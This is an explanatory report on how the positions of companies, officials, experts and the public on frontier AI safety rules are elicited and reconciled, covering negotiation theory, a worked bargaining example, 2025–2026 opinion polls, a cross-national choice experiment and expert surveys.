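# How stakeholder positions on frontier AI safety regimes are elicited and reconciled

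## Positions, interests and the ways to ask about them

A frontier AI safety regime is the set of rules, bodies and commitments, binding or voluntary, that governments and companies use to keep the development of the most capable AI models safe. Companies, officials, researchers and campaign groups disagree about what such a regime should contain. Some want a halt to development, some want licences or compulsory tests, and others want the freedom to publish their models. Elicitation means finding out what a party wants and why, by any method from an opinion poll to a confidential interview. Reconciliation means trying to turn those answers into something the parties will accept. Most of the vocabulary for both comes from negotiation and mediation.

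Demands alone are a poor guide to who agrees with whom. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers two proposals that both provided for outside audits of AI developers. One was Zero Trust AI Governance, a plan published in August 2023 by the AI Now Institute and two other American campaign groups. The other was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed a year later. The campaign groups were worried about consumer protection, civil rights and the market power of large firms, while the bill's drafters were worried about mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks costing $500 million or more.

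The opposite also happens. In October 2023 OpenAI set out its approach to catastrophic risk, and left nearly all the oversight to its own teams and a board it shared with Microsoft. In April 2024 four US senators, led by Mitt Romney, started from much the same fear and proposed that a federal body should license frontier models. One side would have the company decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the other would have the state decide. (OpenAI was answering a British request for voluntary commitments, so its text is a description of its own practice as much as a demand.)

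### Position, interest, crux and fallback

Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project popularized the distinction between positions and interests in *Getting to Yes* (1981). A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the concern behind the demand, which another measure might also address. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation*, a law-teaching text, summarizes the distinction as what you want and why you want it. For example, a developer that refuses a pre-release audit has taken a position. Its interest may be in protecting trade secrets or keeping a launch date, and an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and works to a deadline might satisfy both.

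A party's fallback is what it gets without an agreement. Fisher and Ury called the best fallback the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *Best alternative to a negotiated agreement*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, treats it as the benchmark for any offer, because a party that can do better by walking away has no reason to sign. A company has a more comfortable fallback if it expects no law to pass than if it expects a strict one.

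A crux is a disputed fact or forecast that would change a party's position if someone settled it. The term does not come from Fisher and Ury. Suppose a company says it opposes audits because no outside auditor is competent to do them. Auditor competence is a crux if the company would accept audits by a competent auditor, but not if it would oppose them anyway.

"Reconciled" can describe very different levels of agreement. Unanimity gives every party a veto. The mediator Lawrence Susskind, who directed the MIT-Harvard Public Disputes Program, warns that groups which insist on it invite blackmail, since a holdout can raise unrelated demands. In *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* he therefore defines consensus as overwhelming agreement after a good-faith effort to meet everyone's interests. His test is whether everyone can live with the text. The two differ slightly, because the definition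 lets a group stop while a few holdouts still object, but both require far more agreement than the 55 to 45 vote that opens his guide.

Positions can also be reconciled through a trade, in which each party gives up what it values less in return for what it values more, and neither has to adopt the other's view. In the weakest sense of reconciliation, an authority hears everyone and then decides, and the losing parties' views may not have affected the decision.

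### The parties and their demands

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, the numbers that make up a finished model. Some companies belong to both groups. Legislators make the law and answer to voters, and regulators work out the detail and enforce it. Civil society ranges from consumer groups and trade unions to organisations that exist only to warn of catastrophe, and CSET's analysts caution that these groups often hold opposing views.

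The public rarely takes part directly. Its views usually come from polls, small groups that meet in person, or people who claim to speak for it. Susskind allows proxies for groups that are hard to represent, such as future generations, provided that all the other parties accept them. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) uses an older theory of policy design to explain who gets heard. Large technology companies have both power and a good public image, while marginalised communities may suffer the harms but have little influence on the rules. The choice of whom to ask can therefore bias the result.

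Six demands recur in the debate. A pause is a halt to training or developing more capable models, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Its supporters may want time for safety research, legislation or a treaty, which need pauses of very different lengths. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without a halt, so that safety work can keep up. It leaves open who sets the pace and how to measure it.

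Licensing bars developers from training or releasing certain models without official permission. It needs an authority able to judge applications, and Narayanan and colleagues add that it must not shut out less established firms. Mandatory testing requires developers to have an agency or an approved third party test their models. Supporters of testing disagree about whether the tester should also be able to block a release.

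Open-weight release means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Its defenders want the law to leave it unrestricted, and its critics object that a developer cannot recall the copies. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. One party may seek it to replace fifty sets of state rules with one, while another may want to remove a strict state law without replacing it.

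### Ways of asking

Polls put the same questions to many people and measure the shares for and against. They are quick, but respondents can favour everything without giving anything up. Choice experiments make people pick between whole proposals, which gives a better indication of how much they value each feature.

Interviews gather more detail from fewer people. Susskind structures them as a conflict assessment, in which a neutral outsider interviews the obvious stakeholders, asks each who else could contribute to a deal or block it, and then interviews those people too. The assessor promises interviewees that nothing will be attributed to them by name. The assessor then sorts the interests by category of stakeholder, circulates a draft for correction, and says whether talks are worth holding. If key groups refuse to attend even one meeting about the assessment, Susskind advises against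 going ahead.

In a written consultation, an authority publishes questions or a draft and anyone can answer, so the respondents select themselves. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) reviews research on how much this matters in European Union consultations. Some scholars find a tilt towards business, especially on technical subjects that get little public attention, while others think the European Commission has largely corrected it. In expert rounds, such as the Policy Delphi, specialists give their reasons anonymously over several turns. In deliberation, ordinary citizens get information and time to argue before they answer.

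All these methods record stated preferences, meaning what a party says when asked. Revealed preferences are those implied by its conduct, such as which bills it lobbies against and which commitments it keeps when they become burdensome. For AI companies, the two can appear to differ widely. Tallberg et al. note that the heads of OpenAI and Google have publicly called for regulation, but also cite press reports from June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. That same month, about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. This does not prove that the public calls for regulation were insincere, since a firm can want regulation and still prefer that it be light.

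Conduct does not reliably reveal motive either, since a lobbyist's demand may be a starting point for negotiation. Heymans and Heyman separate declared interests from hidden agendas and find both understudied. Critics often accuse companies of "ethics washing", or endorsing principles they do not put into practice. Heymans and Heyman observe that claims of political motives behind AI guidelines are not backed by a robust method.

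### Two ways to work from documents

The study by Tallberg and colleagues shows the uses and limits of consultation responses as data. In 2020 the European Commission asked for views on a white paper that preceded the AI Act and received 1,216 contributions. The researchers removed anonymous answers, private citizens and bodies outside the EU, which left 505 organisations, about 40 percent of them businesses. They used the respondents' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged six questions about worries (safety, discrimination and so on) into one score and six about mandatory requirements (human oversight, record-keeping, liability and others) into another. They quoted some of the free text as illustration but did not code it.

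| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses are less worried than the other groups and want lighter rules, and the gap is wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. But businesses still score well above the middle of the scale. Technology firms seemed less concerned than other companies, though the difference was statistically weak, and the two wanted similarly strict rules.

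These figures don't show which requirement an organisation would give up to keep another, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to broker an agreement. Each respondent rated each requirement separately and could call all of them very important, and most non-business bodies came close to doing so. The researchers also assumed the organisations' interests. They supposed that firms pursue profit and other bodies pursue other ends, and derived from this the differences they looked for. The consultation predates ChatGPT and concerned AI in general, so it is weak evidence of what the same organisations would now say about frontier models.

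CSET's method analyzes proposals instead of ratings. Narayanan and colleagues ask four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They then look at how the answers depend on one another. For example, a proposal that relies on auditors to check a model can succeed only if such auditors exist and have access. Such a condition is called an assumption, whether or not the proposal states it.

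The analysts applied this to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: the four described above and an academic paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. All five presuppose frameworks for managing risk and some exchange of information between developers, users and government. Four assume that outside auditors have the capacity and access to do the job, although earlier research had found that auditors were not independent enough and audit standards were badly scoped. The proposals overlap much less on which techniques reduce risk. Even people who agreed about the danger proposed different remedies. The academics and the drafters of SB 1047 both feared catastrophe, but only the academics asked for licensing.

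This is more useful to a mediator than a list of demands. The campaign groups and the Californian drafters wanted audits for different reasons, but they share an interest in whether competent auditors exist, which someone can investigate. But the analysts inferred these assumptions, and it is hard to interpret a proposal that doesn't mention one. OpenAI, the drafters of SB 1047 and the senators all assumed that developers can prevent the theft of a model. The other two proposals do not address this, and CSET's analysts cannot tell whether their authors thought it unimportant or just unsolved, which an interview would quickly settle.

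### An invented example of a trade

In a hypothetical negotiation, a regulator wants a developer to undergo an audit before each release and to publish the test results. The developer would rather do neither. Avoiding the audit is worth 70 points to the developer, and avoiding publication is worth 30. The regulator values the audit at 30 points and publication at 70.

Suppose a developer assigns 70 points to avoiding an audit and 30 to keeping its results private, while a regulator assigns 70 to publication and 30 to the audit. If they split each issue evenly, by auditing every second model and publishing half the results, each side gets half of 70 and half of 30, or 50 points. If the developer instead publishes everything in exchange for no audit, each side gets 70.

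If the developer hides its weights by reporting them reversed, as 30 for the audit and 70 for publication, its priorities appear to match the regulator's. Every point one side gains is then a point the other loses, so the trade disappears and both fall back to the even split at 50.

A developer might lie about its weights because doing so sometimes gets it a better deal. It can present publication as a painful sacrifice and ask for concessions in return. Suppose a package includes no audit and the developer publishes five of every seven results. By the reported weights, this is fair, because the developer gets 30 plus two sevenths of 70, which is 50, and the regulator gets five sevenths of 70, also 50. By its true weights, the developer gets 70 plus two sevenths of 30, or about 79.

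| What happens | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of each issue | 50 | 50 |
| Trade on true weights | 70 | 70 |
| Developer misreports, even split follows | 50 | 50 |
| Developer misreports and wins the "fair" package | 79 | 50 |
| Both misreport, and trade on the false weights | 30 | 30 |

The worst case is the last row, where the regulator reverses its weights too. A facilitator then sees an obvious exchange but arranges it backwards, so the developer submits to the audit it wanted to avoid and keeps secret the results it hardly minded publishing.

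A party's fallback if talks fail affects which deals it will accept and how risky it is to lie. If a failed lie leads to the even split, the developer needs better than a 70 percent chance of winning the 79-point package before lying beats an honest 70. Suppose instead that, if talks fail, there is a 40 percent chance that the legislature imposes both measures and a 60 percent chance that it imposes neither. The developer's fallback is then worth 60 points on average and the regulator's 40. Both sides still do better with the honest trade, but the developer would now reject the even split, which gives it only 50. It also needs only about a 54 percent chance of success for lying to be worthwhile, because a failed lie now leaves it with 60 rather than 50.

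### Why parties misreport, and what no trade can settle

David Lax and James Sebenius, whom Susskind's guide follows here, call this the negotiator's dilemma. To find a trade, parties must cooperate and be open about what they value, but that openness puts them at a disadvantage when they compete for a share of the gains. Parties also have other reasons not to answer candidly. A trade association has members to satisfy, and a campaign group that says publicly which demand it would drop may in effect have conceded it. A respondent to a consultation may exaggerate because it expects the authority to choose a position midway between the responses.

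Susskind's remedies all make it less risky for parties to be candid. The interviews are confidential. Parties explore options before they commit to any, and a neutral person may ask each of them "what if" questions in private. The facilitator carries a single draft from party to party without disclosing who asked for which change. This advice comes from a practitioner's long experience of public disputes rather than from an experiment, and it depends on a mediator whom all sides trust.

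Even when parties are completely honest, some of their disputes are about facts, which bargaining cannot settle. Susskind recommends joint fact-finding, in which the parties agree in advance what information they need, who will produce it and how they will treat gaps, instead of each bringing its own experts. If they disagree about a forecast, they can write a conditional agreement, under which stricter duties begin only if a model passes a stated threshold of capability. Optimists and pessimists can both sign such an agreement because each side expects its own forecast to prove correct. Susskind concedes, though, that people may accept the same facts and still disagree about what they mean.

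Disputes over values are harder to settle. Someone who believes that no company may expose people to a risk of mass death without their consent does not weigh that belief against other concerns, and may take the offer of a trade as an insult. Such convictions sometimes rest partly on facts. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of the view that government should do most of the oversight, which depends on government having the staff and money to do it. Evidence about staffing could change the mind of someone who holds that view for practical reasons, but not of someone who holds it because they think a private company has no right to decide.

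## Asking the public: polls and choice experiments

Policymakers learn what the public thinks about AI rules mostly through opinion polls. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cited two polling figures to argue that government policy was very different from what voters want. Without naming the polls, he said that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly.

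The first figure comes from a Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Respondents chose whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules, which fits Wiblin's remark that almost 80 percent of them agree.

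According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026), the interviews ran from April 25 to May 5, 2025, so the figure was eighteen months old by the election. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so a respondent who worried only about leaked personal data would give the same answer as one who worried about losing control of AI.

The second figure is harder to trace, and it does not exactly match any of the polls below. The closest is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), where the shares are 63 percent and 2 percent. Someone may have converted the "two-thirds" in the headline into 67 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) does include the number 67, but as the percentage of adults who disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI.

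Pollsters asked Americans at least six times in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew pays for its own surveys. Fox News paid for a January poll, which it reported in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), and The Economist commissioned three polls from YouGov (2026). The Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran a September poll, which Labow (2026) summarizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

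| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Respondents | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Unsure or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | US adults | 71 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
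| YouGov | July 25–27 | 1,559 adults | 63 | 24 | 2 | 11 |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Some of the spread comes from the answer options. The share saying "too fast" in YouGov's polls fell from 71 to 65 percent in three weeks, but the first poll apparently had no "unsure" option, since its answers add up to 100 percent. In the second, about 12 percent gave no opinion. Among people who did give an opinion, the share was 71 percent in the first poll and 74 percent in the second.

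### How the wording changes the answer

None of these questions includes a trade-off, so respondents can favor slower AI without giving anything up. Support for caution is higher in the published polls that do include one, although one would expect it to be lower. Gallup's 80 percent is one example. Another is a May 2025 Harris poll for the news site Axios, reported in its *Americans to business* (2025). There, 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted speed, even if that meant mistakes.

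The wording probably explains this. Both questions offered only two directions, so people who think the current pace is about right (between a fifth and a third of the public) had to choose one or say they were unsure. Two polls from 2023 show a similar gap without any mention of cost. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in one poll, 49 percent thought AI development was too fast and 30 percent thought the pace was fine. In the other, 72 percent preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up.

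The drawbacks in the 2025 questions are also vague, and the fast option has its own, such as mistakes or weaker security. Neither pollster named a consequence that a household would feel, such as a lost job or a later cancer treatment. The answers show that people tolerate delay in principle, but not how much they would accept.

Mentioning China has a less predictable effect. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks to the United States and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. But 79 percent of Gallup's respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

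*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes the same combination in a survey of 2,051 adults that YouGov conducted for CBS News in September 2026. Most respondents wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also thought America must develop it faster than China. A politician could honestly quote either result. The two wishes are compatible only if the country can slow down and keep its lead, and respondents did not have to say which they would give up if it can't.

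Comparisons between polls are always a little uncertain, because the dates and samples differ along with the words. A single survey with several versions of a question avoids this problem. The AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for regulation, ran one on June 10 and 11, 2026, with 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. These are some of the forced choices in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026):

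| First option | Second option | First (%) | Second (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38 | 47 | 15 |

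Either 63 percent or 21 percent of respondents chose the ban on more powerful AI, which would last until research proved such systems safe, depending on the alternative offered. Campaigners for a pause and their opponents could therefore both cite this survey. Of the same respondents, 82 percent agreed with a statement, presented without an alternative, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The statement and the ban differ in scope, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. Even so, agreement with a statement presented alone poorly predicts what people choose when they have another way to get safety.

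Support for government testing varies less. In the same survey, 71 percent backed mandatory safety tests before release, 65 percent preferred required government review to voluntary review, and 59 percent backed federal national-security testing. Support also seems to change little when developers would need government approval to release a model, although for them waiting for permission is very different from meeting a standard. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an early 2025 poll in which the standards came with compulsory approval by a government board before release. That version got 73 percent support, against 7 percent for no regulation.

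The answers to the institute's question on preemption can be grouped to support either side. Sixteen percent would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let them regulate with no such limit. The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could just as fairly add the first two and report that 66 percent would let federal law take over, at once or eventually.

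### A choice experiment, step by step

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a choice experiment in which people in seven countries picked between whole proposals for regulating AI. (They are two of the three researchers who analysed the European Commission's consultation on its white paper.)

The proposals in their experiment varied in three ways. Each aimed to strengthen either technological innovation or people's safety against AI harms, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. This made eight possible proposals.

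Each respondent first read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in one setting, such as policing. They then saw two proposals side by side, whose features a computer had drawn at random, chose one, and rated each from 1 to 7. The setting changed after three pairs, so each respondent made nine choices across policing, the workplace and warfare. Because the features were random, safety proposals and innovation proposals had the same mix of authors and levels on average, so if people chose safety proposals more often, the purpose must have been the reason.

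The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures the size of that difference. It is the change in the probability that people choose a proposal when one feature switches from one value to another, averaged over all combinations of the other features. For example, suppose 200 people each choose between two proposals that vary only in purpose and author. Together they see 400 proposals, 100 for each combination of purpose and author.

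| Purpose | Author | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Government | 100 | 64 |
| Safety | Firms | 100 | 50 |
| Innovation | Government | 100 | 46 |
| Innovation | Firms | 100 | 40 |

People chose 114 of the 200 safety proposals, or 57 percent, and 86 of the 200 innovation proposals, or 43 percent. The AMCE of safety is the difference, 14 percentage points. This is the average of an 18-point gain when the government writes the rule (64 minus 46) and a 10-point gain when firms write it (50 minus 40). By the same method, the AMCE of government authorship is 10 points. People chose safety rules written by firms slightly more often than innovation rules written by the government, which suggests that on average they care more about a rule's purpose than about who writes it.

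In the real experiment, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Across all seven countries, the AMCE of safety was about 12 points. Government authorship and international rules each added only about 3 points. The effects of the three features are roughly additive, so the average respondent would accept a national rule written by technology firms in exchange for putting safety before innovation.

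This is a much narrower margin than Gallup's 80 to 9. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Judging from the published figures, people chose safety about 60 percent of the time when the purposes differed. The comparison is rough, since Gallup interviewed only Americans, whose preference for safety is among the strongest of the seven countries. But innovation is also a more attractive alternative than Gallup's "reducing rules", which probably accounts for some of the gap.

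Preferences varied by country. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Most of the seven publics favoured international rules, but not those of the two countries whose agreement an international regime would need most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

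Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy is systematically out of line with what citizens want, especially in the United States. This is a broad conclusion to draw from three features with two values each. An AMCE also doesn't show how many people prefer a feature, because a minority who always choose by author can outweigh a majority who care only slightly about authorship.

### Does the public have stable views on technical rules?

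In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on policies they seldom think about, and make up an answer when a pollster asks for one. If he was right, someone who backs national-security testing today might oppose it next month.

AI has mattered little at elections, which gives this some support. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the 2026 midterms. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 percent of registered voters told Fox News in May 2026 that regulating AI was extremely or very urgent, but respondents can call an issue urgent without giving anything up for it.

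People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about different things. In the terms of negotiation theory, they share a position but may have different interests. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. A law on testing frontier models would do little for either group.

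Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the demand for rules. In a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 68 percent called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier. People overstate their knowledge in such surveys, but Lundgren and Tallberg asked their respondents three factual questions, and those who got all three right supported regulation more than the rest. To identify careless readers, the researchers also hid an instruction in a question about news sources, which about 39 percent failed to follow. Those who followed it had slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers seem to have weakened the measured preferences rather than created them.

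Opinion on the general questions has also been steady. In the polls that let people say they were unsure, Pew and YouGov recorded 63 to 65 percent for "too fast" between February and July 2026, and AP-NORC recorded 64 percent in late September. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that by then there had been a series of hacking incidents involving AI, and four leading American AI companies had endorsed a possible pause. In Fox News polls, confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI fell only from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2026. Individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the totals steady. Pollsters would have to interview the same people again to find out.

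The figures for subgroups are less dependable. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern about AI rises with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over, but in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 are more concerned than people over 60.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment tests Converse's argument more directly, because it presented the three settings in random order. The preference for safety was about the same whether a setting came first, second or third. The preference for government authorship was 4 points stronger in the second setting than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average effect of authorship was only about 3 points, respondents must have had almost no preference about it when they began. Converse's argument therefore seems to hold for who should write the rules, but not for what the rules should be for.

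### Distrust of companies and governments

Answers to ordinary polls about who should regulate AI are equally unsettled. When Fox News offered voters a list in December 2025, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options six months later, 62 percent preferred government-led standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. In Gallup's poll, 54 percent said the government should make rules for AI companies, and 53 percent said companies should agree on a shared set.

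The industry's lead in the Fox poll is surprising, because few Americans trust AI companies. In November 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress, which opposes preemption, paid for an online poll of 2,257 likely voters. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 12 percent trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety" and 70 percent distrusted them. A campaign group's poll deserves some suspicion, but pollsters with less at stake also find little trust. In a 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement. Young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it, and Gallup describes public trust as already low.

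Public distrust extends to the government as well as to companies. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, more than chose either party. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 percent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

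In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies. Independent testing may be popular because it relies on neither the government nor the companies. A negotiator can reasonably conclude that the public puts safety first, would accept some delay, and does not want companies to check their own work.

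Polls are much less useful for designing a rule. The most popular measure in the AI Policy Institute's survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which 86 percent supported. The question did not specify a mechanism, which could be controls built into computer chips, a developer's ability to cut off access to its model, or a way to shut down the power to a data centre. Each would put the duty on a different company, and the poll does not show which one respondents preferred.

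## Asking experts: a survey, a Policy Delphi and an adversarial collaboration

Researchers have asked experts about AI safety rules in several ways, and the answers depended heavily on what the researchers asked for. One team asked experts whether they agreed with a list of safety practices. Another also asked for their reasons, and a third asked two opposed camps to name the evidence that would change their minds.

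### Fifty statements about good practice

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It also included Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. The researchers invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 (55 percent) replied between late April and early May 2023. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI labs.

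Respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85 percent agreed with a statement and fewer than 5 percent disagreed. Ninety-eight percent wanted labs to assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, hire outsiders to attack their models in search of faults (red teaming) and restrict how people use them. The only statement that most respondents did not agree with was that labs should notify each other before deploying a powerful model. The most disputed statement was that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, which is close to the demand for pacing, but only 16 percent disagreed with it.

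Lab staff agreed with the statements more than outsiders did, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology are more favourable to the practices. A more mundane explanation is that many of the statements came from what labs already did or had announced, so staff were partly approving their own employers' plans. The gap is also less certain than the reported significance test implies, because the test compared pooled ratings rather than people, and one person's 45 or so ratings are not independent of each other.

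The groups' scores on individual statements are more revealing, though with so few respondents none of these differences is statistically significant.

| Labs should... | All | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| notify people whom the model will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| let other labs' researchers scrutinize models before deployment | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
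| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Lab staff were the least supportive of telling a government and the most supportive of inspection by their peers. They were also less supportive than everyone else of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9).

The wording of the pause statement helps explain why respondents agreed so easily. It applies only if a lab detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", so a lab and its critics can both endorse it and still disagree about every actual model. Other statements use words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". None gives a date, so one respondent may have been thinking of the present and another of five years from now. Schuett and colleagues accept that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but call the result "a feature, not a bug", because others can work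 out the details of a practice that already has support. That is reasonable for red teaming, where the details are mostly technical, but less so for a pause, where people disagree about the details themselves.

Respondents had no chance to explain their ratings. At an online workshop held while the survey was open, 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to good practice. They suggested that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too, that cooperation between labs could raise antitrust problems, and that a lab's own record of a risk could be used against it in court. These are interests rather than positions, and they can't be seen in the ratings alone. A lab that fears lawsuits, for example, might share more if the law protected what it disclosed.

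Some of the practices have since become legal duties, but support among experts was a poor guide to what governments would adopt or keep. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law requires an outside audit before each release, although audits were among the most popular items in the survey. Registering large training runs with a government was much less popular (1.1), yet within months President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report such runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

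### Reasons as well as ratings

A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the reasons behind experts' positions, which a survey like this one misses. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one in mid-2024 on the future of European AI governance. The researchers, mostly from the think tank Demos Helsinki, invited 203 specialists, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Nearly all were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

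To find disagreements, the first questionnaire asked how likely and how desirable future events were, with space for reasons. One event was that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, including open-source ones, within a few years. Only 9 percent thought this likely. The panel split on whether it was desirable, with 48 percent in favour, 24 percent against and the rest neutral. One respondent said that safety was too narrow a reason to act, because the major risk was concentrated power, and that policy on open AI development should address that risk. A developer of open models and a critic of big technology companies could both hold this view, and safety test results would not change either person's mind.

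The researchers measured consensus by adding the shares of the two most popular neighbouring answers on a five-point scale. A total over 80 percent counted as high consensus, over 70 percent as medium and over 60 percent as low. Answers spread evenly across the scale would score 40 percent. On the likelihood of severe restrictions, 41 percent answered "unlikely" and 41 percent were neutral, which counts as high consensus even though half of those people took no side.

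The first round also asked the panel to rank five priorities for AI governance. The average ranks ran only from 2.8 to 3.1, when random ranking would average 3, so the panel as a whole had almost no order of priority, though individual members did. Transparency and fairness came first on average, but at least a quarter of respondents ranked them first and at least a quarter ranked them last. At least half put the safety of advanced models in the middle. Confusion may explain some of the spread, since respondents complained that the ranking questions were difficult, and the researchers dropped them from the second round.

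In a conventional Delphi, the second round shows the panel its earlier answers and asks everyone to reconsider. Ojanen and colleagues instead shared only general findings, let new experts join, and moved to more concrete policies. They did this because they had a very large volume of comments and wanted a wide range of options rather than a group verdict. As a result, nobody had to answer anyone else's argument in detail, so the study identifies disagreements but does not show which would remain after the experts had responded to each other's reasons.

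The panel largely agreed about enforcement. When asked what would keep the AI Act up to date as technology changes, 84 percent rated money and staff for the EU's AI Office and national authorities as important. Fewer said the same of any feature of the law's drafting, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), which the EU favours, came last. Eighty percent opposed relying on industry self-regulation. One respondent said it had failed in Britain, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing but had not provided it.

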